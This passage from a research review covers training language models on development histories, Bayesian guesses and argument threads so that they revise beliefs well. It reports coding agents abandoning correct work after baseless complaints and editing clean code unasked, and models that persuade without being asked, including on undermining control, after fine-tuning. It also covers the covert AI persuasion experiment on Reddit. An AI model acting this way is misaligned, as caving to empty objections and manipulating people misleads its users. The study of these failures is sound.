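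When the researchers also trained the model to predict the tool outputs they had masked in the traces, its score on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning fell from 37.8% to 27.5%. Both scores are low because this test used an earlier fine-tuning recipe. The researchers suggest that predicting long, noisy outputs takes capacity away from learning what to do next.

The benefits of the full mixture partly carried over to larger runs. With 500 billion tokens, the same model gained 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.0 on the multilingual version. A 120-billion-parameter model improved from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a harder set of long tasks, but did slightly worse on two of the other tests.

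### Rebuilding the steps that pull requests omit

*daVinci-Dev*, from January 2026, tries to restore the missing process. It arranges each pull request as a sequence of finding the relevant files, reading them, and making the edits in order. A language model writes a summary of the change to stand in for the programmer's planning, and replaces uninformative commit messages such as "fix" with fuller ones. The resulting corpus has 68.6 billion tokens.

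The reconstruction has the same weakness as the invented thoughts behind finished prose. The researchers identify the relevant files from what the programmer eventually changed, so the rebuilt search includes no wrong files. The summary also comes from a model that has seen the solution. To supply real feedback, they added 3.1 billion tokens of logs from an agent working on executable tasks. They kept about 18,500 runs that passed the tests and 55,500 that failed, though they repeated the successful ones three times in training.

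The control was the same base model with the same fine-tuning but no midtraining. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on the successful runs:

| Midtraining data | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| Python pull requests and agent logs | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| All pull requests | 54.1% | 58.2% |
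| All pull requests and agent logs | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Python pull requests alone made no difference here, but adding pull requests in other languages helped. This part of the corpus is the only one that keeps programmers' comments and reviews in chronological order. It also added 26.7 billion tokens and a much wider range of code, so the improvement may not come from the discussions.

The rebuilt pull requests were far more useful when the later training was weaker. With fine-tuning on a small public set of agent runs, they raised the larger model's score from 38.0% to 46.4%. Adding Python pull requests to the logs also helped. Without any fine-tuning, the larger model scored 47.1% after midtraining on logs alone and 54.8% after midtraining on both, though the second run used about ten times as many tokens. *daVinci-Dev* applied no loss mask during midtraining, which fits poorly with NVIDIA's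 result on tool outputs. It didn't test a masked version, so its gains may have come despite the lack of a mask.

The way researchers prepare pull requests can matter more than whether they use them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started with 16.4 million and kept about 2 million. They compared three versions of a model with 32 billion parameters, all with the same fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, the model without midtraining solved 17.6% of problems. One trained on 17.4 billion tokens of pull requests prepared by an older method solved 20.4%, and one trained on 17.7 billion tokens of their cleaned data solved 30.6%. (These scores aren't directly comparable with those above, because the fine-tuning data and the test procedure were different.)

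Two of the changes are relevant to revision records in general. In a smaller experiment with Python data, replacing ordinary diffs with blocks that quote the old text and its replacement raised the score from 24.4% to 27.8%. Adding the linked issue to the programmer's description raised it from 25.7% to the same 27.8%. The issue describes the problem before anyone has solved it, so it gives part of the reason for the change. Including the reason helped, as it did with editors' comments on Wikipedia, but changing the format helped slightly more in this experiment.

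Zhu and colleagues discarded unmerged pull requests, which made up 24.5% of their raw data. *daVinci-Dev* and the NVIDIA recipe also keep only merged ones. Many unmerged proposals are abandoned, but others presumably failed because a reviewer had a good objection. This filter therefore keeps objections that improved a proposal but removes most of those that stopped one from being merged.

The fine-tuning data included cases where the right response was to leave code alone. Zhu and colleagues added files and passages that another model had wrongly selected for editing, and trained their model to answer "No changes needed" for the irrelevant files. These examples raised the score from 27.4% to 30.6%. Kumar and colleagues had similarly found that a model trained to revise its answers needed examples of right answers that stayed the same.

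The most closely controlled comparison between training on finished code and training on a record of its development uses an invented record. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model imagine how programmers might have built about 300,000 repositories. The model wrote requirements, a plan, and the thoughts and file reads that led to each file. Wherever the imagined programmer wrote code, the researchers substituted the real final file, so the record contains no failed drafts. In a further version, they replaced some thoughts with alternatives that made the real code easier to predict.

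They continued training Llama-3-8B for 20 billion tokens and varied only 12% of the data, which was either raw code from the repositories, the reconstructed process, or a refined version of the reconstructions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model scored 34.8% with raw code, 36.6% with the reconstructions and 37.2% with the refined ones. The largest gain is about four problems. On APTBench, which tests skills that agents need, the three scores were 29.0%, 30.1% and 29.7%. The reconstructions are about two and a half times as long as the code they describe, so the model trained on less code for the same number of tokens and still scored slightly higher. This is encouraging for records of process, but the gains are small, and the experiment can't show the value of real mistakes because the data had none.

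### Review comments as instructions

Review threads look like the most promising part of this material for studying open-mindedness, because a reviewer raises an objection and the author has to respond. Researchers have used them mainly to automate reviewing. *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025) covers the three usual tasks, none of which involves judging whether a comment is right: predicting whether a change needs a comment, writing the comment, and revising the code in response to one.

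In these experiments, models that revise code are generally given the review comment as an instruction. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), for example, prompts a model to implement each comment and scores the result by how closely it matches the code author's actual revision. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes comments. One of its rewards is higher when a second model can implement the comment more easily, so a precise but mistaken objection could earn a high reward.

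Cleaning review data can make it even more one-sided. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) examined 383 pairs of code changes and comments and judged 184 (48%) unsuitable for training. Some were ambiguous, some depended on context the model wouldn't see, and others continued the conversation without proposing or justifying a change. Removing them is reasonable if the goal is a model that writes useful comments, but a question such as "Did you test this with an empty file?" may be how a reviewer and an author discover which of them is wrong.

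*Sphinx* (2026) replaces human review comments with generated ones. It has a language model write an alternative version of a change, then turns the differences between that version and the code the project merged into comments. Because the method treats the merged code as correct, it produces no mistaken objections for an author to reject.

Records of justified refusals exist, many of them in replies to AI reviewers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) classified programmers' responses to these reviews and counted 114 cases of acceptance, 67 of incorrect suggestions and 39 in which the programmer challenged the feedback. In one case, an agent warned that a change had removed required setup steps and would break the build. The programmer replied that the steps had never existed. This is a useful example for a model to learn from because anyone can check the programmer's reason against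 the project's history.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines a larger sample of 17,500 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit that programmers rejected. In 23.7% of cases, the programmer had deliberately accepted the drawback the tool pointed out, and in 18.3% they preferred to write the code differently. Another 10.0% of the comments were outside the purpose of the pull request. Programmers therefore often reject objections that are correct. Labelling all these comments as mistaken would teach a model to dismiss good arguments, so the training data would have to keep the reason for each rejection.

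### How coding agents respond to mistaken objections

None of the training studies above measures how a model responds to a reviewer who is wrong. The best evidence comes from tests of finished models. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had five of Google's Gemini models judge whether a piece of code met each of its requirements. The models then read a complaint that gave no failing case and judged the code again. They reversed 12.2% of their verdicts on requirements that the code did meet. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong.

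A complaint that is equally likely for good and bad code carries no information, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the odds that the code is good. The models could not have known that these complaints were uninformative, and some loss of confidence would be reasonable with a real reviewer, who usually has a reason for objecting. Their behaviour in longer coding sessions is harder to defend, because they made unnecessary edits after 56–80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model, when they could have asked for an example of the failure.

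Bui's remedy was to have the agent write down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence before it saw the complaint. In a test with 20 finished reports and calculations, this cut the share of correct work that the models spoiled from 54.7% to 12.0%. They still fixed 23 of 25 real faults, compared with 24 without the record. When they wrote the record after reading the complaint, they spoiled 45.3% of the correct work. Telling models to stand firm worked less well, because stronger instructions also made them reject more valid corrections.

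Bui changed the procedure rather than the training, but the finding suggests what a good training record might contain. A review thread shows the objection and the response, but often omits what the author had already tested. Without that information, a model can't learn why one author was right to reject an objection and another was right to accept it. An agent's log usually contains the earlier tests, so combining logs with review threads might supply both the tests and the discussion.

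A misleading record can also lead a model away from a correct answer. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, split large faulty changes into ordered commits and gave these histories to agents repairing the faults. The share of successful repairs rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. But in one attempt, an agent repeatedly reconsidered a correct repair because it conflicted with a misleading commit message.

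Agents may also change code when nobody has found anything wrong with it. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (*Your Wish Is My Commit*, 2026) asked five OpenAI and Anthropic models to tidy small, already clean programs ten times in a row, without saying what to improve. Across 3,000 turns, the agents left the code unchanged only 454 times. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, and the agents often started editing again after stopping. Training on merged pull requests might encourage this, since nearly every example ends in an edit, but so might later training that rewards compliance. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

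Researchers could run a more direct test with the three existing versions of Nemotron from NVIDIA's ablation. They could give each version the same mixture of valid and mistaken review comments, then count the real faults it fixes and the times it breaks working code. If the version trained on traces did better on both measures, that would suggest that records of process improve a model's response to criticism as well as its coding. If it fixed more faults only because it edited more readily, it would have an undesirable habit that its higher benchmark scores did not reveal.

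## Training on provisional guesses instead of right answers

Page histories and commit logs differ from finished text in length, content and authorship as well as form, so it is hard to tell which difference a model learns from. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained models on conversations in which an assistant tries to work out what a traveller wants. In one set, the assistant makes the best guess the evidence allows and is often wrong at first, while in the other it always gives the right answer. This is the closest controlled test so far of whether learning from how a belief changes differs from learning only the conclusion.

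### What the right answers leave out

Suppose an assistant knows that a traveller cares about either price or duration, but not which. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the traveller chooses a flight:

belief after = belief before × p(choice | hypothesis) ÷ p(choice)

Here p(choice | hypothesis) is how likely the choice would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing by p(choice), the average of these likelihoods weighted by the earlier beliefs, makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The rule is equivalent to the odds formula given earlier.

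The assistant starts with a belief of 0.5 in each hypothesis. The traveller then takes a cheap flight that is also fairly quick. This choice has a probability of 0.8 if they care about price and 0.4 if they care about duration, so the belief in "price" becomes:

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67

Two more choices bring it back to 0.50 and then down to 0.25:

| What the traveller does | Likelihood if "price" | Likelihood if "duration" | Belief in "price" | Best guess | Right answer |
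|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 | Either | Duration |
| Takes a cheap, fairly quick flight | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | Price | Duration |
| Pays a little more for a quicker flight | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | Either | Duration |
| Pays a lot more for a quicker flight | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | Duration | Duration |

The last column never changes because the traveller cared about duration all along. The column of guesses, unlike the last column, shows that the evidence first pointed to price and that later choices reversed this. If the lighthouse page had been written like the last column, every version would have given the date as 1871, including the one whose editor had seen only the tourist leaflet.

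### The flight experiment

In the task Qiu and colleagues used, a simulated traveller chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The assistant recommends one, then learns which flight the traveller preferred. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplies each weight by the feature's value, and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible sets of preferences, excluding the one in which the traveller is indifferent to all four features.

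The ideal reasoner starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely. These travellers never choose against their own preferences, so every likelihood is 1 or 0. After each choice, the reasoner rules out any set that would have led to a different one. It then averages the weights in the remaining sets and uses the result to recommend a flight.

After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The ideal reasoner was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Llama 3 70B, the best of the language models without special training, improved from 45% to 58%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%, though they faced only 48 of the 624 simulated travellers.

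The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 conversations of each kind. They computed the loss only on the assistant's replies, so both versions of each model could read the traveller's choices, and the difference lay in the recommendations they learned to imitate. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Trained on right answers | Trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses |
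|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Both kinds of training taught the models to improve as they saw more choices. But training on guesses worked better by 13 to 15 points, even though about 40% of those guesses were wrong.

Random errors did not help in the same way. When the researchers replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The ideal reasoner's mistakes, by contrast, follow from the evidence available at the time. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work for general readers, Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain the idea behind the method, which is that imitating best guesses should teach a model to stay uncertain and to update.

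It is less obvious why right answers teach this badly. In theory, a model trained on enough of them would also learn the correct probabilities, because the loss is lowest on average when its predictions match how often each answer occurs. But in early rounds the evidence fits several answers, so which one is right is partly luck. The ideal reasoner's guess depends only on the options and the earlier choices, so it gives the model a steadier target. If luck were the whole explanation, more data should narrow the gap. Qiu and colleagues added examples and saw no significant improvement, although a much larger set might have helped.

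The conversations with right answers also never show a traveller rejecting a recommendation, because their assistant never makes a mistake. The model will face rejections often once it makes its own recommendations. Kumar and colleagues found this kind of distribution shift when they trained Gemini to revise its answers. The test with random errors includes rejections, but it also trains the model to make bad recommendations. A better control would keep the random errors in the conversations but mask them in the training loss, so that the model learned only from the right answers.

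### Transfer to other tasks

The models also did better on tasks they had not trained on. In a similar task with hotels, Gemma's final accuracy was 37% without fine-tuning, 53% after training on right answers about flights and 66% after training on guesses about flights. The other two models showed the same pattern. A shopping task with real products was a harder test, because the possible preferences are too numerous and vague for anyone to calculate the ideal guesses. Gemma's scores on it were 54%, 61% and 73%, in the same order. Training on guesses beat training on right answers by a smaller margin for Llama, 7 points, and by 3 points for Qwen, which was not statistically significant. Models trained directly on shopping conversations reached 81–84%, so much of the skill was still specific to the task.

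Real people are less consistent than simulated travellers. When 500 people stated their preferences and then chose flights, their choices matched what they had said only 60% of the time. Every model predicted these choices less accurately than the simulated ones, but models trained on guesses still did better than those trained on right answers. In a simulation where 10–60% of choices were random, Gemma trained on guesses was more accurate than the ideal reasoner it had learned from, probably because that reasoner assumes every choice reflects a real preference. This is encouraging for revision records, where much of the evidence is unreliable.

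Better beliefs don't automatically produce better decisions. In one variation, the researchers trained Gemma only to state the ideal reasoner's estimate of the traveller's preferences. Flights picked by formula from its stated beliefs were then right 79% of the time, but its own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something similar with reinforcement learning on other tasks. They divided the cost of a bad decision into two parts:

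total regret = loss from wrong beliefs + loss from not acting on those beliefs

Rewarding accurate beliefs improved beliefs but not necessarily decisions, and rewarding good decisions improved decisions without a corresponding improvement in stated beliefs. A model trained on people's changing statements might therefore learn to say it has changed its mind but keep acting as before.

Sun and colleagues also show that newer models have improved. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 made no consequential errors on their simplest problems, in which a model estimates a probability from past cases with at most one feature. With five features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still made errors at high reasoning effort, mostly because their beliefs were inaccurate. Qiu and colleagues trained small models that did not reason at length before answering, so it is unclear whether newer models that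 do would gain as much from this training.

### What the models represent internally

A model could copy the ideal reasoner's recommendations without having anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was true of the trained models from the original study, concentrating on Gemma. Qiu and Linzen worked on both papers. After four rounds of evidence, Gemma's rate of agreement with the ideal reasoner was 0.84 when trained on guesses and 0.69 when trained on right answers.

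The researchers then shuffled the first four rounds, which made no significant difference to either model. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which the order of the traveller's choices shouldn't matter. Replacing one choice with a random one also had no significant effect, while replacing three choices lowered agreement, as expected. Because both models passed, these tests don't explain the gap between the models.

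When the model trained on guesses disagreed with the ideal reasoner, it gave an average probability of 52% to the reasoner's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Its uncertainty also matched the reasoner's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30 for the other model. But both models put over 70% of the probability on their top choice of flight, while the reasoner put 46% on its own. The 46% depends on how the researchers converted the reasoner's scores into probabilities, so this is only weak evidence that the models were overconfident.

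The researchers looked for the ideal reasoner's belief about the traveller after four rounds inside each model. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a chosen quantity from a model's internal states. The mismatch between the probe's reading and that belief, which would be zero for a perfect reading, was 0.25 for the model trained on guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on right answers. Treating all preferences as equally likely would have given a mismatch above 0.6, so both models carried some of the information.

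A probe can find a belief that the model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also planted beliefs. They averaged the internal states from conversations that pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for short flights, and blended that average into the model's state in a new conversation. The model should then switch its recommendation in exactly the cases where the ideal reasoner would. A model that never switched would score 0.5. The model trained on guesses scored 0.77, and the one trained on right answers scored 0.52.

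Swapping beliefs between the models helped separate how good a model's beliefs are from how it uses them. Beliefs from the model trained on guesses raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, while beliefs from the model trained on right answers lowered the score of the model trained on guesses from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore explain part of the advantage, but the model trained on right answers also seems to make less use of the beliefs it has. A further test supports this. When the researchers put each model's decoded beliefs into the ideal reasoner's formula, agreement rose by only 0.02 for the model trained on guesses, to 0.86, and by 0.09 for the model trained on right answers, to 0.78.

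These internal results are less certain than the behavioural ones. The researchers chose the layers and positions for planting beliefs to suit the model trained on guesses, which may have put the model trained on right answers at a disadvantage. Planting beliefs also had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, even though training on guesses improved both models' recommendations.

In one exploratory test, the researchers checked whether the model revises a running belief after each choice or waits and works out its belief from all the choices at once. Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way, so they blocked parts of the model's access to the conversation to see which method it used. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when they left only the connections needed to combine all the evidence at the end, and to 0.56 when they left only those needed for a running belief. The model seems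 to rely more on rereading the evidence than on revising an earlier conclusion. That works for five short rounds, but in a long investigation a model might have to carry a conclusion forward and revise it, and the experiment gives little reason to think this training teaches that skill.

### From an ideal teacher to human ones

The ideal reasoner can calculate its guesses only because it has a complete list of possible travellers, and nobody has such a list of the ways a historian could be wrong about a lighthouse. The shopping results partly address this problem, since training on a task where the calculation is possible helped on shopping, where it isn't. But the shopping task still has a definite answer and gives truthful feedback after every round. The model's beliefs are also about somebody else's tastes, so it has no position of its own to defend, and the task can't show whether longer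 reasoning would entrench its first view.

Human teachers would also start from worse assumptions than the ideal reasoner and respond less well to evidence. The starting assumptions seem to matter less, since a teacher that starts with wrong ones can evidently still be useful if it updates correctly. When Qiu and colleagues gave the ideal reasoner Gemma's own expectations about travellers instead of equal probabilities, the model trained on the reasoner's guesses reached 71% instead of 76%. With the opposite of Gemma's expectations, it reached 66%, still above the 61% from training on right answers.

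Poor responses to evidence are probably more harmful. The model trained on random errors did badly, and people's errors are likely to fall between random ones and the ideal reasoner's. In one example from the study, the traveller had no interest in price, yet most participants picked the cheapest flight in two of three sets. A model trained on such guesses might learn to assume that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Ye and colleagues' arithmetic results are another reason for caution, because frequent retractions did harm when some were unwarranted.

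The data for a direct test already exists. The study recorded 720 people's guesses over five rounds and their beliefs about the traveller after each round. Qiu and colleagues used these records only to compare people with models. Training one copy of Gemma on the human guesses and another on the right answers to the same rounds would show whether the model learns more from people's changing opinions.

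Larger collections of human guesses have also been used to train models, but the aim was to predict what people will do. Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on data from psychology experiments to produce one such model, Centaur. Pirolli's *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes the data as covering over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that each training text contains one participant's complete session, so it can include a sequence of guesses made as evidence came in. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matches human behaviour better than the original Llama does, even on tasks outside its training data.

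Centaur shows that a model can learn patterns in human choices and apply them to new situations. But its tests measure how well it predicts people, including their mistakes. If participants ignore good evidence, Centaur must predict that they will, so a high score doesn't mean that its beliefs have become more accurate. Pirolli also objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. The same doubt led Tsvilodub and colleagues to examine the internals of the flight models.

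Prediction markets provide better human guesses. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as their joint estimate of its probability. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small models to match current prices on the 512 busiest yes-or-no questions on the market Polymarket. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Levy reports that prices worked better than final outcomes as a training target, and gives the explanation described above, that prices are a steadier target. For example, the best forecast that a die will land on six is 1/6, but any single roll rewards a forecast of 0 or 1.

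This is the closest to a human version of the flight experiment, and its result supports the same conclusion, but the comparison is poorly controlled. The models trained on outcomes were given different questions, from other forecasting sites, and looked up information in old versions of Wikipedia articles instead of reading prepared summaries. Levy also scored the price-trained models by how close they came to market prices, which is what they had trained on. A more controlled simulation was inconclusive. Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and trained a model on the results of simulated coin flips with those odds. The model did almost as well as one trained on the exact answers in one run, but little better than one that had learned only the answer format in another.

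Levy used one price per question, so the models had no examples of an estimate changing. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) uses trading histories from 120 markets, but as input for predicting the outcome. To imitate how a belief changes over time, a model would have to predict each new price from the earlier prices and the news that arrived in between.

Pooling many people's guesses removes some of their individual errors. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 comparison in which the median forecast of a group of ordinary people had a Brier score of 0.121, while expert forecasters scored 0.096. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Market prices and group medians could therefore be better training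 targets than most individuals' guesses, although a model that copied them perfectly would also copy their mistakes. Prices and medians also leave out the reasons for each change, which a page history sometimes keeps. Traders need to know how a question will be settled before they bet on it, so there are few markets on questions where people disagree about what would count as an answer.

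## Training on transcripts of people arguing

Unlike market prices, threads on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView record the reasons for a change of mind. Users post an opinion with their reasons for holding it and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with a "delta" (the symbol Δ) and explains how and why the view changed. This makes the thread an unusually complete record of one person's change of mind, containing the earlier belief, the objection, the later belief and the reason for the change.

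*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, comprising 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments. Even on this forum, most people kept their view. About 30% of threads with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster contained a delta.

### What earns a delta

Some predictors of a delta have little to do with the quality of the argument. In threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. A little back-and-forth with the poster was associated with success, but challengers who replied five times almost never won a delta, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times did. Part of this decline is probably due to selection, since a poster who is persuaded early has no reason to keep arguing.

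To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each winning reply with a losing reply that used similar vocabulary and responded to the same post. The winners tended to be longer and calmer, contain more links, and use more words that weren't in the original post. A simple statistical model based only on the overlap between reply and post picked the winner in 65.1% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

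It was much harder to tell from a post whether its author would change their mind. People did no better than chance, and a statistical model did only slightly better, scoring 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Posters who wrote "I" were somewhat more likely to be persuaded than those who wrote "we".

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) studied rhetorical strategy in 3,051 of these discussions. They used language models to label each reply for ten strategies, then estimated how each strategy was related to winning a delta. Conceding a point had the largest positive coefficient (0.86), followed by building empathy (0.39). Challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48) had negative coefficients. Even using logic and evidence had a small negative coefficient (−0.16), though the label may have covered replies that merely mentioned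 evidence.

These are correlations, and one possible explanation is that people reward whoever is nice to them. In a companion paper, *Change My View* (2026), Freeborn and colleagues defend an explanation that is more flattering to the posters. New evidence can push two reasonable people further apart if they disagree about how to weigh it, so a challenger may first need to establish some shared assumptions, and conceding a point is one way to do that. Someone who distrusts official statistics, for instance, won't be persuaded by more of them. The deltas can't show which explanation is right, and a model trained on them could learn either to be nice or to establish shared assumptions.

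The forum has other problems as training data. Its posters are volunteers who accept that they may be wrong, so they are probably easier to persuade than most people. The delta is also a yes-or-no signal, so the same mark can stand for a complete reversal, a small qualification or just a good point. A missing delta is even harder to interpret, because the poster may have rejected the reply, been privately persuaded by it, or never read it. Posters also write for an audience, so some may award a delta to seem reasonable or withhold one out of pride.

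### One thread, two opposite lessons

Suppose someone posts that the council should switch off the Harrow Point light because ships now have satellite navigation. One reply says, "People like you would close every historic building." Another points out that kayaks and small fishing boats often don't have it, and that the coastguard's log shows several of them steering home by the light. The poster tells the first person that history has nothing to do with it, but gives the second a delta and writes, "I was only thinking of ships. Keep the light, but automate it."

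A developer can train a model on either side of this exchange:

persuader: p(winning reply | post)

persuadable model: p(poster's response | post, reply)

The two models train on the same text with different loss masks, so the first learns to write the argument about kayaks, while the second learns to respond to it, and to respond differently to the remark about historic buildings. The second model would need both kinds of response in its training data, because Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained only on successful revisions abandoned more of its correct answers.

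Refusals may be harder to collect than the number of failed comments suggests. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, counted 7,254 opinion-changing comments among 864,890 in the forum's social and political threads, or less than 1%. But a developer can't treat all the others as refusals, because a poster who didn't answer a comment may not have considered it. Only the comments that a poster answered without awarding a delta show somebody considering an argument and rejecting it.

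### Training the persuader

Researchers have mostly trained models on the persuader's side of these arguments. The best-known case is a disputed experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, who posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling its users. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three conditions. In the generic condition, a mixture of three language models received only the post. In the personalised one, the same models also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

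The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that their authors didn't later delete:

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on winning replies | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The model trained on winning replies did about half as well as the models without that training. The comparison is imperfect because the other conditions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and the intervals overlap slightly. But the training could plausibly have lowered performance, because imitating human arguments moves a model towards the human level, which makes it less persuasive if it was already above that level. Winning replies also don't show what separates them from the many similar ones that failed.

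The experiment became notorious over its ethics. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that critics objected to the lack of informed consent, and that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the ethics committee had recommended changes that were not legally binding, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The figures above therefore come from a short abstract, and a full paper might have answered some of the questions about them.

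Dönmez and Falenska found that models didn't need the forum's data to write appealing arguments. They asked three older models to reply to ChangeMyView posts and had crowdworkers compare the results with human comments that had won a delta. In 83% of cases, the crowdworkers thought the model's argument was more likely to change the poster's view. But they were guessing what would persuade someone else, and they may have been responding to the models' manner. Nearly all the generated replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with "I understand your perspective".

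Other projects have trained on measured changes of belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes fine-tuning on the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from an earlier study. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations on 707 political issues to train a reward model, which predicted how much each turn would change the listener's belief. They report that such training can substantially increase persuasiveness. The reward model had to learn something about how listeners respond to arguments. A persuadable model would need the same knowledge, but the researchers used the reward model to make another model more persuasive.

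*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B tried to persuade people without being asked more often after it was fine-tuned on examples of harmless persuasion. The rate rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories, from 25% to 33% on topics that involve undermining control, and from 0% to 4% on claims that are uncontroversially harmful. Fine-tuning a model on whole ChangeMyView threads without a loss mask might have a similar effect, because the threads contain far more challengers' comments than posters' responses.

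### Training on the people being persuaded

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on the responses of ChangeMyView's posters. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, and it uses new discussions in which every participant both argued and listened. This design removes several of the forum's weaknesses, because the participants were paid recruits who all had to contribute, and the researchers knew which messages each person had been shown. Most importantly, participants stated their opinions privately as well as publicly.

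The cleaned dataset covers 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements on which Americans disagree, such as "Euthanasia can be justified" or "Angels are real". Participants first rated their agreement from 1 to 6 in private and gave a reason. They then met the other three members of their group one at a time. In each meeting, both people wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes. After all three meetings, they again gave a private rating and a reason.

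The researchers then had language models play the participants. Each model received one person's demographic details, first private opinion and first public post. One model, for example, played a 41-year-old married Republican who worked in finance. In the main test, four simulated participants held the whole discussion among themselves, and the researchers compared the outcome with what the real group had done.

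The main measure was the change in the spread of opinion within each group:

change in spread = standard deviation of the four final opinions − standard deviation of the four first opinions

A negative change in spread means that the group's opinions moved closer together. If four people start at 1, 2, 5 and 6 and only the first person moves, to 2, the spread falls by about 0.3. Among the real participants, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.10 on average. When Llama-3.1-8B played the same people, the spread fell by 0.34.

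In one discussion, a participant called the mainstream news biased and "billionaire-owned" at the start and still thought so at the end. The untrained model playing this person produced text about "a change of heart" and moved from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement.

Chuang and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama on about 17,000 examples from other groups. Each example contained everything one participant had seen so far, followed by what that person wrote next. The loss covered only the person's words. These examples match the persuadable side of the exchange described above, except that most responses are ordinary conversation. After this training, the spread of private opinions fell by only 0.06, slightly less than among the real people. The character who distrusted the news now kept that opinion to the end.

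The researchers repeated the experiment with two other small models, and with topics that had not appeared in training. The table shows how far the spread of private opinions fell before and after fine-tuning:

| Who took part | New groups, familiar topics | New groups, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 → 0.06 | 0.47 → 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.67 → 0.30 |
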